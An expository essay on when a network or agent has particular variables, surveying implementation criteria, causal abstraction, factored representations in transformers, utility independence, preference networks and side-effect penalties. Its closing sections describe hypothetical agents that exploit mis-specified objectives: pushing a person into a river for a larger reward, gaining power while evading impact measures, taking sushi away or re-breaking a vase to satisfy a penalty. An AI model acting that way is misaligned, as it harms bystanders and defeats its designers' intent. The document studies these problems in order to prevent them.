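Causal representation learning and related methods look for the variables behind a data set. A network trained on the same data might represent those variables or different ones, or its state might not divide into variables. To find out which, researchers need a criterion for when a physical system, such as a network running on a computer, has a particular factorisation. If the criterion is too loose, every system will meet it for every factorisation.

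### Rocks and automata

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how easily a loose criterion fails. He argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, the kind of machine that Hartmanis and Stearns split into parts. Suppose a machine without inputs alternates between states A and B. Outside forces constantly act on a rock, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. We can therefore label all its physical states during minutes 1, 3 and 5 as A, and all those during minutes 2, 4 and 6 as B. Under these labels the rock alternates between A and B, just as the machine does.

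The argument also applies to factored states. If someone moves the room's switch once a minute and the wiring keeps working, the room alternates between (down, off) and (up, on). We can label the rock's odd minutes "switch down, agreement *yes*" and its even minutes "switch up, agreement *yes*", so that the rock appears to have both variables.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, whereas a machine's rule also covers states that it never enters. Chalmers found that requiring the right behaviour in those states too is not enough. A system with a reliable clock and a dial can meet this requirement for any automaton without inputs, because each setting of the dial can stand for a run from a different starting state. He attributed the problem to the automata, whose states have no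 internal structure.

Chalmers defined combinatorial-state automata. The state of such a machine is a list of values, one for each of its parts, and its rule gives each part's next value from the current values and inputs. The machine is close to a factored MDP without chance or reward. A physical system implements it only if the system has a separate part for each value in the list, and if every combination of values leads to the next values that the rule requires. Chalmers suggested that each part should occupy its own region of the system. With 20 binary parts, the system has to behave correctly from each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values. A rock doesn't have 20 regions that affect one another in the right way, and relabelling its history doesn't create them.

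By this standard, a system has the variables "switch" and "wiring" only if it has one part for each, and changing one part while leaving the other alone has the effects that the model predicts. A neural network may not have a separate region for each variable, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and information about one variable may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and look for a variable in a subspace, which is a set of directions in that space. If they can divide up the space too freely, the criterion may no longer exclude anything.

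### Matching a network to any algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a general theory of such claims for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The theory is meant to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Under it, a network implements a simpler algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The standard test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the part assigned to a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

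To find the parts, they first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs form a finite or countable set
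- every layer retains enough information to identify the input
- some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. When someone swaps the value of a variable, the map can produce activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map itself is computing the algorithm, much as Putnam's labels supplied the automaton's structure.

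Flexible maps had the same effect in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm for the task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps could match the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to models whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

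A natural restriction is to allow only linear maps, which here can rotate or reflect the space but not bend it. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's success roughly followed the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training. In the room example, the restriction can change which variables a network has. Suppose a network represents the switch as left or right in a plane and the lamp as top or bottom, so the four states are the corners of a square. Agreement groups opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one pair from the other. Under linear maps, this network therefore has the variables switch and lamp but not agreement, whereas a nonlinear map could recover all three.

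The restriction to linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, roughly that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and they admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Their maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

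Testing on new cases provides another restriction, since the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained different names from those used to fit it. A claim that a network has certain variables therefore means most when researchers fix the class of maps in advance and the chosen map also works on unfamiliar inputs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim must concern a specific feature, because nobody can refute the claim that some unspecified feature is linear. The survey also distinguishes forming a representation from using it, since a linear function may recover a variable from the activations even if nothing later in the network depends on that variable.

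### Transformers and five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on data whose factors they knew. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In this experiment, five hidden processes each emitted a symbol at every step, and each combination of symbols had its own token. Three of the processes had three possible symbols and two had four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. The network received only arbitrary token numbers, which didn't show which tokens had symbols in common.

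To predict well, the network has to keep track of what the sequence so far reveals about each process. For a process with three hidden states, that means a probability for each state, and since these sum to 1, two numbers are enough. Two of the processes have no finite set of hidden states, but they also need two numbers each. The network could store this information in two ways. A joint code covers every combination of the five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored code gives each process its own two-dimensional subspace, for a total of 10 dimensions.

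The factored code is much smaller, but it can't represent correlations between the processes. For example, if an observer of the room thinks in terms of switch and agreement and sees that the lamp is on, the probability that the switch is up rises to 0.93, and so does the probability of agreement. A factored code stores only these two numbers and treats switch and agreement as independent. It therefore gives a total probability of about 0.13 to "up, *no*" and "down, *yes*", whereas a joint code would give them zero because the lamp is off in both states.

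Shai and colleagues compared three kinds of data:

| Data | How the processes relate | Is a factored code accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | each runs on its own | yes |
| Chain | the behaviour of later processes depends on symbols from earlier ones | yes, because each token reveals all five symbols |
| Noisy | each runs on its own, but a random token sometimes replaces the true one | no |

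Noise prevents the observer from telling which tokens are genuine. A token carries information about all five processes if it is genuine and about none of them otherwise, so the observer's beliefs about the processes become correlated.

#### Dimensions and angles

Shai and colleagues' main measurement was the number of dimensions the activations use. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the next, and so on, and counted how many directions account for 95% of the variance. A perfect joint code would need about 135 directions, and a perfect factored code would need 10. When the processes were independent, the count fell from about 100 before training and settled at 10 or 11. A linear function of the activations could also recover the predictive information about each process.

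The main networks, at 120 dimensions wide, were too narrow for the full joint code, so their low count alone would be weak evidence of factoring. But networks 480 dimensions wide, which had room for the joint code, also used the factored code. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference.

To test whether each process has its own subspace, which a low count doesn't show, Shai and colleagues held the symbols of four processes fixed, varied those of the fifth, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. After training, the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, but together the directions spanned only 12 dimensions. The totals would be equal if the processes shared no directions, so the separation is good but not exact. Even equal totals would not prove that the subspaces are at right angles, since two lines can meet at a narrow angle and still span a plane.

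A second measure, the overlap between two processes' subspaces, is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. During training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only when computed on each process's two main directions, the number a factored code needs. Low overlap can be uninformative in a large space, where even random planes are nearly perpendicular. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, gives the overlap expected by chance as the number of dimensions in the target subspace divided by the width of the representation, which is 0.017 for two dimensions out of 120. The trained activations mostly occupy about 11 dimensions, though, and random planes confined to those would overlap by about 0.18, so near-perpendicular planes there are unlikely to be an accident.

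The embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector before the first layer, already had the factored structure. The trained table used about 12 dimensions. Encoding each process's symbols separately requires 12, two for each of the three processes with three symbols and three for each of the two processes with four symbols.

#### Factoring when it costs accuracy

The networks trained on the chain also settled at 10 dimensions, so the processes don't have to be independent of one another for a network to factor them. Shai and colleagues made the noisy data by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens, to test whether networks would factor even when factoring made their predictions less accurate. At every noise level, the activations fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise they stayed close to the factored code, but with 10% or more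 they later spread into additional dimensions, and the predictions improved.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions before others whatever the data. Training's more general tendency to make whatever changes reduce errors fastest would also explain it, because tracking each process separately probably removes most of the error before the correlations matter. The results don't show whether training favours factored solutions in particular or whatever is simplest to learn first. The 95% threshold also leaves out 5% of the variance, which could contain information about the correlations.

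Two older types of network showed a weaker version of the same effect. A recurrent network 32 dimensions wide used about 10 dimensions, but one 64 wide used about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, used more than about 10 even at a width of 32. All these counts are far below the 135 or so that a joint code needs.

The networks were small, and the data came from five processes that the experimenters had designed. The method for finding the subspaces requires a list of the underlying processes, and nobody has one for ordinary text. The experiments also measured what a linear function can recover from the activations, which may differ from what the network uses. The structure in the embedding suggests that later layers use the separate subspaces, but confirming this would require intervening on them.

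Shai and colleagues argue that the pressure to factor is even stronger in larger models. Twenty processes with three states each would take 40 dimensions in a factored code and about 3.5 billion in a joint one, so no existing network could hold the joint code. But a large model could still use a compressed code that doesn't follow the factors.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reach a much less hopeful view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Every neuron has a value at each pixel, so its activity can also be displayed as an image, which makes the whole computation visible.

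One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them and sometimes added neurons. This network produced an image of a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network in standard layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. The second network's skull was effectively identical to the first network's.

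Inside the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network had a disorderly patchwork of patterns, and symmetry appeared only in its output, after 12 layers without it.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, it distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be separate interfere with one another. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each concept and keeps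 independent concepts apart.

Comparing outputs can't distinguish these networks, since both give the same colour for every pixel. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent on observations but different under intervention. The two possible arrows between the room's switch and lamp also differ only under intervention.

The disorder might have come from looking along the wrong directions, since rotating a tidy set of axes can make it look scrambled. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined the principal components of the activations and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. The contrast also held for two other Picbreeder images. But the evidence is mainly pictures that readers have to judge by eye, with no measure comparable to the dimension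 counts for the transformers.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause. People guided the evolved network's ancestors, its algorithm added complexity gradually, and symmetry emerged long before the skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed target images without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

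Shai and colleagues cite this work and consider their own results grounds for optimism. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement. Their five processes varied separately in every training sequence, whereas the skull network was trained on a single picture in which the mouth never opened, so nothing in its data identified the mouth's width as a variable. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the symmetry was visible in the picture and the network still didn't use it.

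### Evidence from larger models

Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in large models. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. If the model had a single procedure for addition, the kind of object shouldn't matter. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Such failures are only indirect evidence of fracture, because a shortage of pictures of apes' hands could produce the same result. If a newer model no longer fails in this way, that doesn't show it has a single procedure, since it may have learned enough separate ones.

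Studies of internal computation give better evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer that was trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, but came to represent the state of the board. Later analysis found that it updates the squares using many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a piece has just landed on a particular square and two neighbouring squares are occupied. A model can therefore have sensible variables, such as the squares, and still compute their values in a fractured way. In a Bayesian network, this would be like having the right variables but many overlapping, special-purpose tables.

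*Beyond Language* (2026) looks for a subspace in language models that represents a concept regardless of its format. If concept and format were separate factors, a subspace fitted to some concepts should also work for others. When half of the 18 concepts were held out, a classifier that used only the subspace identified them 29–43% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. This is good evidence that the subspace captures something general, although most of the identifications were wrong. The subspaces of different models were also similar, with correlations above 0.79 even between GPT-2 and Llama.

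*Everyone Was Right* separates the representation of a word into an effect of the particular word, an effect of its class, and an interaction between them. A perfectly factored code would have no interaction. The paper describes the representations as "both abstract and holistic", which suggests that language models only partly factor their representations of words.

Researchers don't yet have a standard measure of fracture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) notes that a network's error on its task can't show how good its representation is, so networks known to have good representations, such as the Picbreeder networks, are especially valuable. The paper proposes training an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the regular patterns of the Picbreeder neurons. The autoencoder can then act as an additional training target that encourages regularity in other networks.

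### A factored code in the brain

Brains, which no engineer designed, offer a comparison with trained networks. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, recorded thousands of neurons in monkeys that memorised a sequence of locations and reproduced it after a delay. During the delay, the activity was close to a sum of contributions from several low-dimensional subspaces, one for each position in the sequence. The same subspaces described the activity for new sequences and helped to explain the monkeys' behaviour.

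This is an efficient way to remember a sequence. With six locations, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sequences of three, but only 3 × 6 = 18 pairs of a position in the sequence and a location. The subspaces involved large, overlapping groups of neurons, so a search for a separate region for each position would have missed them. As with the transformers, the study shows that the variables can be recovered from the activity but does not test the effect of changing one subspace and leaving the others alone.

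### No ontology, or many

The LessWrong post that divided a cognitive system into an ontology O and a reasoner R also gives a reason to doubt that trained networks have this structure. Its example is an image-recognition network in which each layer builds more detailed features from those of the layer before. If the later layers do the same kind of processing as the earlier ones, there is no layer at which the features are complete and reasoning starts. The network then has abstractions spread across its layers rather than a single set of concepts that a reasoner takes as its input.

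This objection is stronger against the two-stage definition than against an ontology of variables. The five processes had separate subspaces both in the transformer's embedding and after its final layer, so there was no obvious point where the ontology ended. That doesn't matter if the ontology is the set of variables, because a network can represent and use the same variables throughout. The objection is still open for large models, since nobody has shown that a manageable list of variables accounts for most of what such a model represents.

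The post also rejects a theoretical reason to expect world models. A theorem by John Wentworth implies that an optimal system must reconstruct the correct probabilities for the state of its surroundings if it stores as little as possible while preparing for a wide enough range of later tasks. The post argues that nobody trains real networks on such a range of tasks, and that real networks lack the separation between a model and a decision-making part that the theorem requires. The small transformers provide evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. They were trained only to predict the next token, yet a linear function could recover the predictive information for each process from their activations.

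Another concern in the post is that a network might have many ontologies. Different pairs of O and R might reproduce the same behaviour, and if every layer could serve as the boundary between them, the concept of an ontology would explain little. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes this concern precise, because with unrestricted maps a researcher can find whichever variables they look for. Sutter and colleagues also cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can match the same network.

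Restricting the maps reduces the number of candidates. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers representations that are weighted sums of feature directions, where the weights describe the input, for example whether it mentions cats. The paper proves that if the features are also accessible from the representation, only one such decomposition exists. It acknowledges that some readers may doubt the linear hypothesis rather than accept such a strong conclusion.

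Even a unique list of features need not be a factorisation. The theory predicts that some features form hierarchies, such as "animal" and "cat", and no input can mention a cat without mentioning an animal. A similar problem arises in the room if a network has separate directions for switch, lamp and their agreement. A linear function can recover all three variables, but any two of them factorise the four states, so reading the activations can't establish which two the network uses as primitives. Researchers would have to change one direction at a time and see which of the others the network updates.

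Some networks may have no single factorisation. If GPT-3 had one procedure for counting stationery and another for counting birds, it had no single variable for the total, and "many ontologies" would describe it accurately. The factorisation can also change during training. With heavy noise, the transformers passed through a stage in which five separate factors described them well, then added dimensions for the correlations that those factors leave out.

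## Stating goals over variables

The simplest way to specify a goal is to give each state a number, its utility. Someone who only wants light in the room can assign utility 1 to (up, on) and (down, on) and 0 to the other two states. The numbers are the same whether we describe the states by switch and lamp or by switch and agreement. A utility function on whole states can express any ranking of them, so dividing the states into variables doesn't make any new ranking possible.

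The same objection applies to gambles, which are probability distributions over states. A standard theorem of decision theory shows that if a person's preferences between gambles meet fairly weak conditions of rationality, there is a utility function on the states such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Variables can still shorten the list of numbers. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, point out that N states need N − 2 independent utilities, because the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. The room needs 2 utilities, but a model with 20 binary variables needs 1,048,574. In the paper, first published in 1995, they look for independence conditions that shorten utility functions the way probabilistic independence shortens a joint distribution.

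### Utility as a sum

The most convenient form has one term for each variable:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For 20 binary variables, this form needs only 19 independent numbers. It applies exactly when the variables are additively independent, meaning the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each variable the same probabilities, even if the correlations between variables differ.

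One direction of this theorem is easy. If utility is a sum, expected utility is the sum of the terms' expected values, and these depend only on each variable's own probabilities. For the other direction, take two variables and choose reference values x₀ and y₀. One gamble gives equal chances of (x, y) and (x₀, y₀), and another gives equal chances of (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). Both give each variable the same probabilities, so the person must be indifferent between them. Therefore

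u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)],

where the first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y. Bacchus and Grove credit a general version of the theorem to Peter Fishburn, and recommend Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* for the wider theory.

Additive independence is a strong condition. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, someone has a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither, the expected utility is 2.5. Both gambles give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the person prefers the second, in which health and wealth always occur together.

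These preferences satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence. The person's preferences between gambles on health don't depend on wealth, and their preferences between gambles on wealth don't depend on health. When every set of variables is utility independent of the rest, utility is either a sum of one-variable terms or a product of such terms plus a constant. Here utility is a health factor (3 with health, 1 without) times a wealth factor (2 with wealth, 1 without), minus 1. This gives 5 for both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither.

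### "Lamp on" as a goal

With switch and lamp as the variables, "lamp on" needs only one term, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. With switch and agreement as the variables, no sum of a term for each can express it. Suppose one gamble has equal chances of (up, *yes*) and (down, *no*), and another has equal chances of (up, *no*) and (down, *yes*). In both, the switch is up half the time and agrees with the lamp half the time, so any such sum has the same expected value. But the lamp is always on in the first gamble and always off in the second.

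Utility independence fails too, because the better switch position depends on whether the lamp agrees with the switch. A product can still express the goal if its factors can be negative. If *up* and *yes* count as +1 and *down* and *no* as −1, the lamp is on exactly when the product is +1. But these factors don't represent separate preferences, because someone with this goal has no preference about the switch alone.

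| Variables | Independent with the room's probabilities? | Is "lamp on" a sum of separate terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, lamp | no | yes |
| Switch, agreement | yes | no |
| Lamp, agreement | no | yes |

The variables that make the probabilities simplest are therefore not the ones that make this goal simplest. This mismatch also affects the calculation of expected utility. According to Bacchus and Grove, when utility is a sum of terms, the calculation requires only the probabilities of the variables in each term. These can take almost no extra computation if the method for computing probabilities already keeps a table over those variables. If it doesn't, the modeller may have to add links to the network. The network over switch and agreement has no links, but this goal needs one.

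A modeller can avoid the choice by keeping switch and agreement as primitive variables and adding the lamp as a derived one. Fishburn's theorem still holds when only some combinations of values are possible, so it applies here. With all three variables, every utility function on the four states is a sum of three terms, one for each variable. This is because the probabilities of "switch up", "lamp on" and "agreement" together determine the probability of every state, so no two different gambles match on all three.

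In larger models, this approach can require as many numbers as the full table. Agreement records whether an even number of the two statements "the switch is up" and "the lamp is on" are true. To express every possible utility function over 20 binary variables this way, we would need a similar variable for every group of two or more of them, for a total of 1,048,575 variables including the original 20. Derived variables shorten the description of a goal only if the goal depends on a few of them.

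### Terms that overlap

Many goals fall between a plain sum and a full table. In generalised additive independence, the terms can share variables, as in

u(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z).

A person's utility over three variables can sometimes be written as a sum of three terms, one for each pair of variables. If each variable has ten values, these terms have 300 entries in total, compared with 1,000 for the full table. Bacchus and Grove prove that utility has such a form exactly when the person is indifferent between gambles that give the same joint probabilities to the variables in each term.

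They also examine conditional additive independence, which a graph can show. Two groups of variables have this property if they become additively independent once the remaining variables are fixed. Every utility function has an undirected graph that shows all its independences of this kind, which isn't true of probabilistic independence. But the condition misses some useful structure. In the formula above, every pair of variables shares a term, so the graph links all three and doesn't show that the utility function is simpler than a full table.

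*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that the generalised form covers everything from simple sums to "flat" utility functions with no structure. When terms share variables, however, their numbers are harder to obtain from people. We can add any function of y to f(x, y) and subtract it from g(y, z) without changing the total, so the separate terms have no fixed meaning. The paper therefore rewrites them in a standard form whose numbers have a fixed meaning.

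If the utility function has a suitable form, an interviewer can ask about a few variables at a time. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas, 2012) proposes a procedure that uses only such questions, so people never have to compare complete outcomes. Few people could do that if each outcome specified 20 variables.

### Other things being equal

People often state preferences without numbers. Someone who prefers a round table to a square one usually means a table of the same height, wood and price. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) builds preference networks from such comparisons. For each variable, the user names its parents, which are the other variables that affect which of its values the user prefers. The user then ranks the variable's values for every combination of the parents' values, with all other variables held fixed.

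In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements determine a complete ranking:

1. fish soup and white wine
2. fish soup and red wine
3. vegetable soup and red wine
4. vegetable soup and white wine.

The diner never compared fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine, but the first dinner ranks higher because only the soup differs and the diner prefers fish soup. Getting the wrong soup is therefore worse than getting the wrong wine, and in general, preferences about a parent variable take priority over preferences about its child.

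Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network without cycles is always consistent. One can find its best outcome by going through the variables from parents to children and giving each its best value. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that comparing two arbitrary outcomes, by contrast, is NP-hard even without cycles. Some comparisons also have no answer. If the diner prefers fish soup and white wine but neither preference depends on the other, the network doesn't determine whether fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with white.

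Variables reduce the numbers needed to specify these preferences, and they also determine what "other things being equal" means. For example, "I prefer the switch up, other things being equal" implies that (up, on) is better than (down, on) if the variables are switch and lamp, but that (up, on) is better than (down, off) if they are switch and agreement. Someone who only wants light would reject the first comparison and accept the second.

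"Lamp on" also causes trouble in a preference network over switch and agreement. Suppose its owner tries to express the goal by declaring no preference about the switch, a preference for agreement when the switch is up, and a preference for disagreement when it is down. Then

- (up, *yes*) is better than (up, *no*)
- (up, *no*) is as good as (down, *no*), because only the switch differs
- (down, *no*) is better than (down, *yes*)
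- (down, *yes*) is as good as (up, *yes*), again because only the switch differs.

By this chain, (up, *yes*) would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues use a pair of variables with the same structure to warn against careless statements of indifference. They suggest either making each a parent of the other, which works here but can produce contradictions elsewhere, or merging the two into one variable. With switch and lamp as the variables, the owner can simply prefer the lamp on.

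### Goals that depend on more than a state

A utility function can express any ranking of states, but a reward for each state and action can't express every ranking of the policies an agent could follow over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this for tasks defined on a given set of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a simple case in which two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state that neither reaches. A designer might prefer one of them, but no reward can make it score higher.

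Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find limits of the same kind for goals that combine several rewards. A single reward function that ranks all policies correctly must be a weighted sum of the separate rewards. No single reward function can therefore express, for example, the goal of maximising the smaller of two expected total rewards. The best action under that goal may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, which the state might not record.

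Modal goals concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". If the transitions are fixed and known, each state determines whether a return is possible, so we can define a derived variable for this and reward it. But if the transitions change, for example because a door that used to open is now locked, the same state no longer allows a return and the old reward is wrong.

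These proofs assume a fixed set of states, so adding a variable, such as a running total, can sometimes remove a limit they establish. But the person who sets the goal may not know which variables the agent has, a case that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves to future work.

### What counts as a side effect

Designers can't list everything they want an agent to leave alone. One response is to penalise the agent for any change to its surroundings beyond what the task requires. The penalty compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, so a ranking of states alone can't determine it. Its size also depends on what counts as one change.

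Suppose the room is in the state (down, off), the wiring works, and an agent has to turn the lamp on. It can flip the switch, which leads to (up, on), or rewire the lamp, which leads to (down, on). If the penalty is the number of variables that change, which method is better depends on which variables describe the room.

| Variables | Changes from flipping the switch | Changes from rewiring | Method with the lower penalty |
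|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, lamp | 2 | 1 | rewiring |
| Switch, agreement | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Lamp, agreement | 1 | 2 | flipping the switch |

With the most obvious variables, switch and lamp, the penalty favours tampering with the wiring over using a working switch, because a normal consequence of moving the switch counts as a second change.

#### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the objective U = u − μR, where u is the AI's task, R measures its impact and μ sets the importance of low impact. To define R, they compare the world with the AI turned on to the world with it off. These worlds always differ at the level of atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing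 numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values for all of these count as the same. R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.

The variables don't have to capture anything that people value, and their definitions can be rough. The stock exchange figure, for example, could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The designers hope that, with so many variables, an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. But they have to leave out variables too closely connected to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, because those would reveal that it is on even if it did nothing important.

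This R avoids the problem with the switch because it depends on which states the variables distinguish together, so replacing switch and lamp with switch and agreement leaves it unchanged. However, it stays small when the AI controls only some of the variables. Suppose there are 20 binary variables that would otherwise be independent and equally likely to take either value. If the AI fixes one of them, no combination's probability changes by more than about one in a million. If it fixes ten, the largest change is about 0.001, and if it fixes all 20, the largest change is almost 1. Deterring control of ten variables would therefore require a far larger μ than deterring control of all 20. Armstrong and Levinstein note that softer measures could replace the maximum.

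They also consider comparing the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variances and peaks, without choosing variables. This still needs a measure of distance between worlds, so they want the result to hold for many natural measures. Another difficulty is that the AI might produce a distribution with a similar shape but concentrated on worlds optimised for its task.

R depends on probabilities that the AI calculates, so it isn't a utility function on states. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this a risk, because an agent whose goal isn't a utility function may have a reason to change that goal.

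#### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, try to avoid predefined features altogether. They criticise methods that rely on such features as requiring too much human input for complex environments. Their own penalty compares the agent's current state with a baseline state and asks which states are harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline. If R(s; t) measures how easily the agent can reach state t from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty for being in s instead of the baseline b is the average over all states t of

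max(R(b; t) − R(s; t), 0).

The penalty's effect depends on the choice of baseline. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because some states would have become unreachable once the person ate it. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the penalty led it to save the vase and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. The researchers avoid both problems by comparing the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that step.

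An older measure depends only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Suppose the state consists of 100 vases, each intact or broken for good. Breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 if we ignore how long it takes to reach a state. Breaking the other 99 as well raises the penalty to just under 1.

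In the room, relative reachability treats the switch and the wiring alike, because the agent can undo either action in one step, whichever variables we use. But the penalty depends on how finely the model divides the states. If a vase is simply intact or broken, the penalty for breaking it is 0.5. If the model distinguishes 999 arrangements of the pieces and the agent can move from any one to any other, breaking the vase makes one state in 1,000 unreachable, and the penalty is 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value access to some states much more than to others. They suggest giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but leave this for later work.

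Attainable utility preservation replaces access to states with the agent's ability to achieve a set of other rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises it further to arbitrary scoring functions, which someone still has to choose. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

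### Forbidding a means to an end

Sometimes a designer doesn't mind if part of the world changes, but doesn't want the agent to use that part to achieve its goal. A company may accept that its recommendations affect people's tastes, but object to a system that makes those tastes more predictable in order to get more clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into robust and delicate parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately.

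A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's actions and for utility. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from an action through that variable to utility. To remove the incentive to control delicate variables, a path-specific objective evaluates each action as if those variables behaved as they would under a default action. The action's effects through all other variables still count.

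In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, finds it blocked, and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The reward for reaching the ice cream is the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't make the agent treat them differently.

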